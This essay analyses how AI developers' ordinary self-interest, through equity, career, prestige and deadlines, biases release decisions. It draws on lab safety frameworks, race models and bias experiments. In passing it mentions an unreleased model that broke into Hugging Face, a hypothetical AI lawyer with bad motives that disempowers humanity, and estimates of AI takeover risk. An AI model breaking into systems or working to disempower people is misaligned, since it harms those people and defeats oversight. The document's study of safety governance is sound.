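# How ordinary self-interest among AI developers weakens safety decisions

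## The developer who is neither malicious nor selfless

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, decide many times a year whether a model is safe enough to release to the public, to their own staff or into a test environment. Most of the people who make these release decisions have pay, shares, reputations and schedules that depend on the answer. Ordinary self-interest means giving those things some extra weight, without any wish to cause harm. Economists and accident investigators have long studied such motives in other industries. Writers on AI risk have focused less on them than on criminals who misuse models and on models that pursue their own goals.

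In an invented example, a team lead at a frontier lab has promised a launch for Thursday. Under her lab's rules, a model that can solve half of a set of hacking tasks needs extra safeguards before release, and those would take two months to build. The model solved 46% of the tasks on one run and 53% on another. One tester thinks it would score higher with better tools. Another has noticed that solutions to some of the tasks have been online since spring, so the model may have remembered them. A cleaner test would take three weeks. The team lead has already delayed the launch once, a rival is about to launch, and she will receive a large block of shares in March if she still works there. She reads the transcripts for an evening, decides that the leaked solutions explain the higher score, writes "below threshold" and approves the release.

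She believes everything she wrote in her memo, and her conclusion may even be correct. But if she had seen the same two scores with no launch date and no shares at stake, she would probably have asked for the three weeks. Ordinary self-interest accounts for that difference, which is hard to see from outside because nobody can observe what she would have decided without those incentives.

A malicious developer wants the harm itself, or wants something that requires it, as a saboteur does. The team lead would be horrified by the harm. A colleague who wants no harm but deletes the 53% run falls somewhere between them. Her motive may be the same as the team lead's, but she knows that others would decide differently if they saw the result, and she hides it from them. Knowing deception is a sensible place to draw the line, partly because it tends to leave traces that an investigator can find. The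 line is still a bit blurry, because leaving the remark about better tools out of a one-page memo could be summary or concealment, and even the memo's writer might not know which.

The developer at the other end is wholly devoted to safety and would make the same decisions if her money, job and reputation were not at stake. She may still be in a hurry. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a "rushed reasonable developer" who shares a safety researcher's values and beliefs but hurries because, for example, it would be disastrous if a competitor caught up. It contrasts this developer with one who has different beliefs or values and makes concessions on safety only under pressure. The team lead fits neither description. She agrees with the safety researcher in the abstract about where to put the threshold,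 and drifts away from it only when Thursday gets close.

This border can be very hard to find from the inside. A commenter on the forum post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* points out that AI company staff often think their company's survival makes the world safer, because it would use its power better than whoever replaced it. The commenter is worried that people at so many different companies believe this about their own. They can't all be right, and because they own shares, they also benefit financially from acting on the belief.

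### Four pressures and two ways they act

Career pressure discourages caution because everyone at the lab knows who asked for a three-week delay, but nobody can point to the disaster it prevented. Asking for a delay can therefore hurt a person's career even when it was the right decision.

Equity is a share in the company given as pay. It vests, or becomes the employee's own, once she has worked there long enough. Equity ties her wealth to the company's value. Unvested equity also gives her a reason to stay on good terms with her employer, because she usually forfeits it if she quits or loses her job over a launch.

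Prestige, the wish to have built the best model or to have built it first, may matter more than money to senior people at AI labs. In the discussion under *Irresponsible Companies*, a commenter who works at OpenAI guesses that many of the more senior people there no longer work for financial gain, and want to achieve something great in machine learning or help shape the future. This is one person's impression of colleagues, but if it is right, changing how labs pay people would leave much of the problem unsolved.

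The deadline can affect the team lead's decision even if it offers her no gain. It limits how much evidence she can collect before she has to answer, and it makes further testing look like an obstacle, an effect safety researchers call production pressure.

These pressures can lead a person to knowingly accept a risk to others for her own benefit. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, gives an example. Someone must either deploy the largest model to date or try to call off the project, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the one that endangers humanity. She values humanity's future a lot, but at no more than ten times her career, so a 1% risk to it is as bad to her as losing at most a tenth of her career. If calling off the project would damage her career more than that, she deploys.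 If her whole career depended on deploying, she would have to value humanity's future at more than a hundred careers before she stopped. Her reasoning contains no mistake, because she gets the benefit while other people bear nearly all of the risk. If she also expects a rival to deploy a similar model anyway, stopping seems even more pointless to her.

I suspect few people would write those numbers down and sign underneath.

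A biased belief is easier to live with than a risk knowingly accepted, because someone who has come to think that the risk is 0.1%, or that there is none, doesn't feel she is trading anything away. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence, usually without realizing it, so that it supports the conclusion one would like. The team lead had two decent explanations, and she examined the one that would have meant a three-week delay much more critically. Earlier launches that went fine make this easier. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this effect normalization of deviance, in which a breach of safety norms comes to seem normal because nothing has gone wrong yet.

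A company can end up with biased beliefs even if nobody in it distorts the evidence. *Irresponsible Companies* gives the example of a project with a true extinction risk of 10%, and people whose estimates of that risk vary randomly. If the company hires only those who find the risk acceptably low, its staff will sincerely underestimate it. The OpenAI employee in the comments calls selective hiring "very real", since many people who worry about extinction refuse to join.

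The threat of a fine or a lost bonus makes the trade less attractive to a developer who knowingly gives up some safety for personal gain. It has less effect on a developer who believes the model is harmless, because she also believes she will never be fined. In her case, it would help more to have someone with no stake read the test results. Most real developers are probably a mixture of the two.

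### A threat model for the team lead

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, and the motive, means and path involved. The practice comes from computer security. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind apply it to misuse. They describe the possible attackers and their motives, ask what a model would let those attackers do, and estimate the damage. The results help a lab decide which capabilities to test for and which safeguards to build. A threat model can be written for the team lead in the same way.

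| Part | A criminal who misuses the model | The team lead |
|---|---|---|
| Who | An outsider with an account | An employee with authority over a launch |
| Motive | Money, ideology or revenge | Career, equity, prestige, deadline |
| Means | Prompts that defeat the model's refusals, false identities | A signature, and the first reading of the test results |
| Path | Gets around the safeguards | Concludes that the model doesn't need them yet |
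| Harm | The attack | A dangerous model in use without matching safeguards |

The developer's decision causes harm only if someone then misuses the model or the model misbehaves on its own. Self-interest among developers therefore matters mainly because it makes these familiar threats more likely to cause harm.

A self-interested developer is in some ways easier to guard against than a criminal, because she doesn't look for loopholes and would obey a clear rule. But identity checks and usage monitoring don't stop her, because she is authorized to use the systems. Her colleagues may not correct her either. When reviewers have unrelated biases, some of their errors cancel out, but reviewers who hold the same shares and face the same deadline are biased in the same direction, so approval from one more of them adds little.

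### Who decides, and where judgment enters

Most of the rules for these decisions are in safety frameworks, where labs publish the safeguards that different capabilities require. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, common features include conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards fall short, and tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities. Frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

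OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company reviews models for severe risks. After training a model that the framework covers, the company runs automated tests with preset warning levels. Staff compile the scores, and any observations that affect how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed a danger threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research. If the model has crossed a threshold, a second report describes the planned safeguards and the remaining risk, and the group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

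The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, can do so without the group, and appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports. OpenAI (2025) told participants in the Paris AI summit that this committee can delay a major release until it is satisfied about safety.

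So at OpenAI the team lead would not have the last word. Her interpretation of the 53% would go to more senior people as one of those observations in the Capabilities Report. Whether a model has reached a threshold depends on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about the quality of the tests, such as leaked solutions. This latitude is reasonable because tests have flaws, and a mechanical rule would hold back some harmless models and let through some dangerous ones. But the latitude also lets the wish to launch influence the decision. That wish can also influence whether an updated model is tested at all and what counts as "sufficiently minimize", which has no numerical definition.

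Developers also make judgment calls well before public launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections at each stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further back and argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

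Outsiders now have some part in assessing developers' safety work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for Risk Reports and external review of them. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, request such reviews and approve the reviewers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside research organisations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

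OpenAI's safety arrangements keep changing. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework its foundation. By August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company had concluded that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Who does the testing is also disputed. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported the team's break-up in July, and that OpenAI says the team remains.

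OpenAI also had an ambiguous result that summer, but handled it differently from the invented team lead. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra. It paused work on the model. After more testing, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. "Cannot rule out" is a useful standard because it makes doubt count against release. The case shows that developers don't always give in to launch pressure, though OpenAI had unusual reasons to be careful after another of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that same summer.

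### Does risk analysis overlook this developer?

Shah and colleagues sort AI risks into four areas. In misuse, a user causes harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm against that intent. Mistakes are harms that the system causes without realizing it, and structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organizations or systems, with no single one at fault. The main driver they name for structural risks is "Incentives, culture, etc." They then concentrate on misuse and misalignment, and both definitions treat the developer's intent as a fixed standard that the harm violates.

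The paper's reasons for leaving structural risks aside are reasonable for a technical paper. Such problems often need a bespoke approach and new norms or institutions, which one developer can't supply, and the paper does warn that competition could cause a race to the bottom on safety. But the team lead fits awkwardly even in the structural category, which covers harms that a change in one person's behaviour would not have prevented, with causes slow enough to leave plenty of time to respond. She could have stopped this release by acting differently, and she had one evening to respond. Her replacement would inherit the same date and the same kind of shares, though, so the pressure on her is structural even if the decision isn't. The examples in the category range from AI companions to misinformation and gradual loss of human control, and none concerns a lab's own staff. The paper does mention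 the managers who neglected engineers' concerns before the Challenger disaster, but as an analogy for AI systems that split a task into parts and lose important information between them.

OpenAI likewise plans its safeguards around malicious users and misaligned models. It also considers insiders, but only as possible malicious actors. The advisory group, the board committee and the company's channel for raising concerns could all catch an honest insider's bias, but no threat model in the framework covers that kind of insider.

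This kind of developer is easier to find outside the formal taxonomies. AI Impacts described one in 2022, and the developers Redwood describes are similar. Company policy has also begun to address what a career rewards. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that the managers responsible for a training run should answer for its safety in their performance reviews, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report. This literature mostly lacks measurement. *Irresponsible Companies* offers its list of mechanisms as "an existence proof rather than an accurate picture", and the AI Impacts argument likewise rests on what seems plausible, without data on how often developers trade safety for personal gain or how large a risk they accept.

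## What economic models predict about a self-interested developer

A little algebra turns the career example from AI Impacts, in which someone deploys a model despite a 1% chance that it endangers humanity, into a general formula. A developer can release a model now or take a slower and safer course, such as three more weeks of tests. Releasing now brings her a private gain g, which might be a bonus, a promotion or shares that keep their value. It brings everyone else a social gain G, the benefit of having the model sooner. It also adds some probability p of a disaster, which would cost her l and everyone else L. She treats each dollar that society gains or loses as worth a of her own dollars. A completely selfish person has an a of zero, and someone who cares about strangers' money as much as her own has an a of one. Releasing looks worthwhile to her as long as

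g + aG > p(l + aL)

so the added probability of disaster at which she breaks even is

p = (g + aG) / (l + aL)

As an invented example, let g be $200,000, l $20 million, G $200 million and L $1 trillion. The $20 million covers her savings, her career and the danger to her own life. Economists infer a price for that danger from the extra pay people want for slightly riskier jobs. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, uses $10 million per life as an example.

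| Weight a on society's dollars | Added risk she accepts | Expected loss to others at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 1% | $10 billion |
| 0.00001 | 0.67% | $6.7 billion |
| 0.0001 | 0.18% | $1.8 billion |
| 0.001 | 0.04% | $390 million |
| 1 (impartial) | 0.02% | $200 million |

Someone with a weight of 0.0001 values a stranger's dollar at a hundredth of a cent. At that weight, a trillion dollars of harm to other people counts as $100 million to her, five times what she would lose herself. The harm to others would therefore worry her more than her own ruin, yet she would still accept about nine times as much risk as is good for society.

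Because L is so large, a little extra concern for others greatly reduces the risk she will accept. At a weight of 0.001, or a tenth of a cent per dollar, her limit is about twice society's. A larger personal stake raises her limit. If g were $2 million, as it might be for someone with a lot of equity, she would accept a 1.7% risk at a weight of 0.0001. Her own loss is also capped, since she can't lose more than she has, and limited liability similarly caps shareholders' losses.

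In AI Impacts' second case, a customer can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. He believes that the AI lawyer has bad motives and that handing resources to such systems is gradually disempowering humanity, and he cares about this. But his own purchase adds almost nothing to the problem, so he hires the AI and saves $9,900. He faces a tiny p and a modest g, while the person deploying the largest model faces a big p and a big g, yet both go ahead knowing what they are contributing to. AI Impacts expects such situations to be common if advanced AI is dangerous, because the harm may arrive decades after the decision, people usually care less about strangers in the future than about themselves now, and many say they don't intrinsically care whether humanity lasts.

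The formula includes only the risk that a developer's own release adds. If she expects a rival to create four-fifths of the same danger anyway, her release adds just one-fifth, so she will release a model five times as dangerous as she otherwise would. Every lab can reason this way at the same time and conclude that it adds very little danger, even though the total is no smaller.

### When the estimate is wrong

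The p in the formula is the developer's own estimate. If she believes the risk is a third of its true size, she accepts a true risk three times as high as she would with an accurate estimate. The selfish developer accepts 3% instead of 1%. This bias multiplies the effect of caring too little about others, so the developer with a weight of 0.0001 accepts 0.55% instead of 0.18%, which is about 27 times society's limit. Even an impartial developer with the same bias would accept 0.06%. Experiments are needed to test whether personal stakes distort estimates this much.

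Estimates this small are also very hard to check. Polborn gives the example of Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, whose colleagues feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the oceans or the atmosphere. Compton at first thought it better to lose to the Nazis than to take any chance of that. He later said he would stop if the chance came out above roughly three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project went on. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because what mattered was whether the physicists had the right model of the explosion at all, and suggests that 1% might have been a more realistic estimate. A developer trying to tell 0.02% from 0.18% faces much the same problem, and has more room to choose the number she prefers.

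The formula also puts deaths and money on one scale. It assumes that a person who would take a 1% chance of losing $20 million in exchange for $200,000 feels the same about every other gamble with those odds, but many people don't. Someone who refuses on principle to gamble with other people's lives has no break-even point, so the formula is wrong for her.

### How small leanings add up

A lab makes many release decisions. If it makes twenty releases, each at the 0.18% limit and with independent risks, the chance of at least one disaster is 3.6%, compared with 0.4% at society's limit. Most real releases would fall well below the limit, so the 3.6% is closer to the maximum her rule permits than to a forecast.

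Several reviewers can catch flaws that one developer misses, but this protection can weaken a lot if each reviewer leans slightly toward approval. Suppose four people check a model, any one of them can stop the release, and each misses 20% of fatal flaws. If their errors are independent, the probability that all four miss a given flaw is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If a lean toward approval makes each of them miss 30% instead, the probability rises to 0.81%, about five times as high.

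The benefit of having four reviewers depends almost entirely on their independence. If the four share a bias and always err together, they miss 30% of fatal flaws, exactly as one reviewer would. Most teams are probably somewhere in between. If launch pressure makes all four reach the same verdict in one case out of ten, and they judge independently in the other nine, they miss about 3.7%. Hiring more reviewers of the same kind can't bring that below 3%, because the shared verdicts alone account for 3%.

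### Paying for launches and hoping for safety

Safety can suffer even if nobody at the lab weighs a disaster against a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a worker who divides her attention among several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop teaching creative thinking and drill whatever the tests covered. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test.

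A lab can easily see whether a launch happened on schedule, but it is much harder to see how carefully someone read the transcripts of a safety evaluation. If both tasks draw on the same limited attention, even a small bonus for launches gives the worker a reason to spend less time on the transcripts, since reading them carefully earns her nothing extra. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, meaning the job is worth nothing without it, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind an uncertain income.

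In less extreme cases, the best bonus rate for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of slightly more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of slightly more effort on the unmeasured one. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If the lost safety work is worth more than the launch work that replaced it, the expression is negative and the employer should discourage the measured task. If the two tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and a bonus for one improves both. This would be the case for a lab whose safety tests also improve its product, at least for those tests.

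Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also explains why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays cause them a lot of trouble, while commercial clients often do. Commercial clients can specify and monitor quality, so a builder can't easily earn the bonus by doing careless work. By the same logic, a launch bonus does less damage at a lab with good safety evaluations than at one where nobody can tell a thorough test from a quick one.

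An employer can also protect the unmeasured task by removing the reward for whatever competes with it. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a personal essay by an OpenAI researcher, gives an example from software security. Developers have a direct economic incentive to write new features and a weaker one to invest in security, and security bugs often harm people other than the developers. The computer scientist Donald Knuth stopped adding features to his typesetting program TeX in 1990 and has only fixed bugs since, and the program is now nearly free of them. Few companies could afford to do the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give one person the measurable work with strong incentives and another the rest for a fixed wage. This supports one half of structural independence, in which the people who judge safety neither report to nor are paid by those who gain from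 release.

Two of the model's assumptions matter a lot for AI labs. The first is that workers enjoy some amount of work and will follow instructions about how to divide it, so a fixed wage doesn't make them idle. This seems reasonable for safety researchers, but visible launches also bring prestige and future job offers, and an employer can't remove those rewards. The second is that the employer wants the unmeasured work. If most of the harm from a bad release would fall on outsiders, a lab may value safety too little, and a contract well designed for the lab's goals would then produce too little safety work.

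### Racing with rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI then succeeds with probability s or causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

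The teams settle at a safety level where no team would gain by changing its own level alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e to the team. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and the added risk of disaster in those races lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

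With µ = 1, a brilliant team taking every precaution only ties with a hopeless one taking none. The formulas from Armstrong and colleagues then give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
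| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These results are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a team treats a disaster as no worse than losing the prize, and at full enmity as no worse than coming second. Whether each factor raises or lowers risk is more interesting than the predicted level of risk. Risk falls when skill matters more relative to corner-cutting (a higher µ), and when teams mind losing less. It is higher when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing, because a team that learns it is weak compensates by taking fewer precautions, and a leader that sees a rival close behind also takes fewer. Adding teams usually raises risk. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

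Later work complicates the result about information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that learning about rivals can also reduce risk, because rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less. Timing also matters. In the Armstrong model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so no team can respond to what a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously. In that model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its progress can build a longer lead before its rival reacts.

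The firms in this model care only about profit, but they sometimes hold back. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that danger is low, a race is the only stable outcome of the kind the paper mainly studies. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both stable, and at high levels only restraint is. Concern for the rest of society would make restraint easier. But the firms in the model know how dangerous their work is. Real firms that mistook a high danger for a low one could race even when slowing down would serve their own interest.

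*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competitors affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that dropped out would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

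That critical number also determines how extra resources affect safety. More money or computing power per firm always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms can spend more on both safety and speed. Above the critical number, extra resources raise the risk. Restricting chips could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few firms, and Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

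Polborn's earlier model gives nearly the opposite result about the number of developers. In it, the least restrained developer alone determines the chance of catastrophe, and each developer's share of the prize depends on its relative strength. With N developers, the temptation to loosen restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0 for one developer, 0.25 for two and 0.16 for five. Two developers are therefore the worst case if the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner in a larger field. Maximum recklessness is always a possible equilibrium, because once one developer has dropped all restraint, any other that stays careful gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer.

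Whether merging labs would reduce risk depends on unsettled modelling choices. The 2026 paper assumes a fixed pool, which fits an industry short of chips better than one where each new entrant attracts new investment. Polborn's version fits best if a single reckless lab can ruin the outcome for everyone.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why labs go too fast. A lab bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, and arriving first improves its chance of a commercial prize. In an illustrative scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A research spending rule common to all three labs would extend this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The prize accounts for 65% of this reduction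 in risk, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the prize accounts for 44%.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, and Gan sets how strongly the prize motivates labs so that they choose that speed. The model therefore can't show that labs race this hard, only what would have to be true if they did. It does help answer whether one conscientious lab can slow the rest. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment by one firm can lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

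*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to treating the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If that is right, many racers are mistaken about their own interests, and better information might slow them down even if their incentives stayed the same.

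### Hurried developers and pressured ones

A developer who takes a large risk may not be self-interested. For the "rushed reasonable developer" described by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, keeping a rival from catching up is part of G in the break-even formula. If a delay would let a reckless rival do $1.6 billion of expected damage, G rises from $200 million to $1.8 billion, and an impartial developer accepts a risk of up to 0.18%. The self-interested developer who valued a stranger's dollar at a hundredth of a cent had the same limit. Nobody could tell the two apart from their decisions, and the self-interested developer has a motive to believe she is impartial.

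They would respond differently to help, though. A rushed reasonable developer adopts whichever safety measures reduce risk most for their cost, so cheaper measures directly increase safety. Shlegeris also expects that she would usually spend more on safety if given more resources, much as in the Chicago model with few firms. He thinks the effect is weaker in practice because advances leak between companies.

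Shlegeris calls the contrasting case, in which a company makes concessions only under pressure, "limited political will". Pressure can still work well if it comes from people who understand the risk, such as valuable employees who could quit. If the company will give up a certain amount to keep them, and they choose how to spend it, they will pick the measures that reduce risk most. Because they work there, they can also see whether the company does what it agreed to do.

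Pressure works much less well when it comes from people who know less or want something else. A company that wants to calm employees with poorly considered opinions will choose whatever calms them with the least effort. If it answers to outside assessors, they will concentrate on what they can justify to their own audience, and so will the company. Regulators may require specific measures that they had to choose in advance, partly because those measures are easy to verify. In each case the developer is penalized for looking unsafe, and she can reduce the penalty without lowering p. Shlegeris warns that such pressure can produce safety theater, meaning measures that satisfy an audience without reducing the risk much. A company that gets credit only for visible safety work will neglect work that is harder to see, which is the same problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described with teachers.

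A legal cap on the probability of catastrophe would avoid this in principle, since a company would have to find the cheapest real reductions in risk to stay under it. Shlegeris doubts that governments will set one that works. He expects companies to impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, and thinks that a government that believed this would do something far more drastic than negotiate the percentage. If a company were judged to be within a risk limit, he would suspect the assessment before the limit. He therefore favors safety techniques that outsiders can check and that still work when the company using them isn't very sincere. In an earlier post, *Ten people on the inside*, he imagined about ten worried employees getting cheap protections adopted at a careless company. He still considers that useful, but has since put more weight on pushing companies to make larger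 sacrifices.

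## Experiments on how personal stakes bend judgment

Psychologists have tested how far a personal stake shifts someone's estimate of risk, which the break-even formula can't show. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) became the standard account. In this account, people who want an accurate answer reason in the ways they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular answer reason in the ways most likely to produce it, for example by recalling the facts on one side more readily. But they can't make themselves believe just anything, because they still have to construct a justification that seems reasonable.

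The team lead's two scores fell on either side of the threshold, so she could easily find a reasonable-sounding justification for writing "below threshold". If the model had solved 90% of the tasks on both runs, she would have struggled to justify that, even with the same shares at stake. Kunda's account therefore suggests that self-interest distorts judgment most in close cases.

### Taking a side

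Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, had 98 business students negotiate a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. In each pair, one student played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and reports. Before negotiating, each guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same material, and they earned money or course credit for a close guess. The judge had awarded $30,560. Among pairs who got no further help, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average.

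Every five minutes without a settlement cost each side $5,000 in simulated legal fees, which counted toward the students' grades. Even so, 35% of these pairs hadn't settled after half an hour. Across the whole experiment, the two guesses differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that didn't.

In a 1995 experiment with the same case, the researchers had some participants read the file before learning which side they were on. Their guesses were much closer together, and more of them settled. Much of the bias therefore seems to arise during the reading. Babcock and Loewenstein likewise conclude in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. A lab could apply this by having someone interpret the test results before learning the model's planned launch date.

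The bias also appears outside lawsuits. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that in simulated strikes, negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome favored their own side. Babcock and Loewenstein also found self-serving judgments of fairness in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

A release decision is more like an audit than a lawsuit, because the person making it is supposed to be impartial. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29%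 of the time and the investor's auditors 21% of the time. Age and years of experience made no difference.

This was a very weak conflict of interest, since the clients were imaginary and nobody's job depended on the answer. The auditors were also on their guard. Their consent form had the word "bias" in its title, and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. An effect under these conditions is impressive, but the evidence is not overwhelming. If the role made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about once in 27 experiments. The auditors' own valuations also leaned toward the client, but the difference was not statistically significant.

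Moore and colleagues then ran an experiment with real money, though not with auditors. They put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side, and gave everyone the same information about a company. After advising their clients, the agents wrote a valuation that only the experimenters would see. The experimenters asked them to be as impartial as possible and paid them an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel of eight professors had given the company. On average, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

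These agents had no reason to lie in private, so they probably believed their numbers. They knew that their role had influenced them, but not how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by an average of $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

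In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this gradual compromise "moral seduction" because professionals often don't notice how much a conflict of interest has influenced them.

### Does a fixed wage help?

Moore and colleagues also tested whether the fixed wage from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would protect judgment. Some agents got a flat $9, some earned more when the sale price favored their client, and some could receive up to $10 afterwards if the client chose to reward them. The bias did not differ significantly between the three groups. Agents on the flat fee favored their client even though they gained nothing by it. Spending a few minutes getting to know the client made no significant difference either.

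The pay experiment doesn't rule out an effect of pay. Only 56 people played agents, about nine for each combination of side and pay scheme, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The sums were also small. An agent whose pay depended on the price earned 50 cents for each million dollars, so moving the price by $4 million was worth $2.

The result suggests that a fixed salary may not make a safety tester impartial if she works for the launch team, because she would still be looking at the evidence on the team's behalf. Her independence therefore has to cover who she reports to as well as how she is paid.

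### Choosing not to look

The team lead also decided not to collect more evidence. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) studied that kind of decision with a game. One player chooses between option A, which gives her $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which gives each of them $5. When players could see what both people would get, most gave up the extra dollar.

In another version, A still paid the player $6 and B still paid her $5, but a coin flip had decided which option was better for the stranger. Half the time it was A, in which case taking the extra dollar harmed nobody. The player could click a button to find out for free. About half the players didn't click, and generosity fell.

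Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the game with paper folders to test whether some players had left the stranger's payment hidden just to save effort. Players had to open one folder to see the payment or another to leave it hidden, so both choices took the same effort. The experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. Players still avoided the information, although only 27 people made the decisions.

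*Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026) reports a much larger, preregistered test in which 878 people divided money between themselves and a charity. The table shows the results for choices in which the participant's gain came at the charity's expense.

| Experiment | Generous choices, effects visible | Generous choices, looking optional | Chose not to look |
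|---|---|---|---|
| Dana and colleagues | 74% | 37% | About half |
| Larson and Capra | 78% | 22% | 53% |
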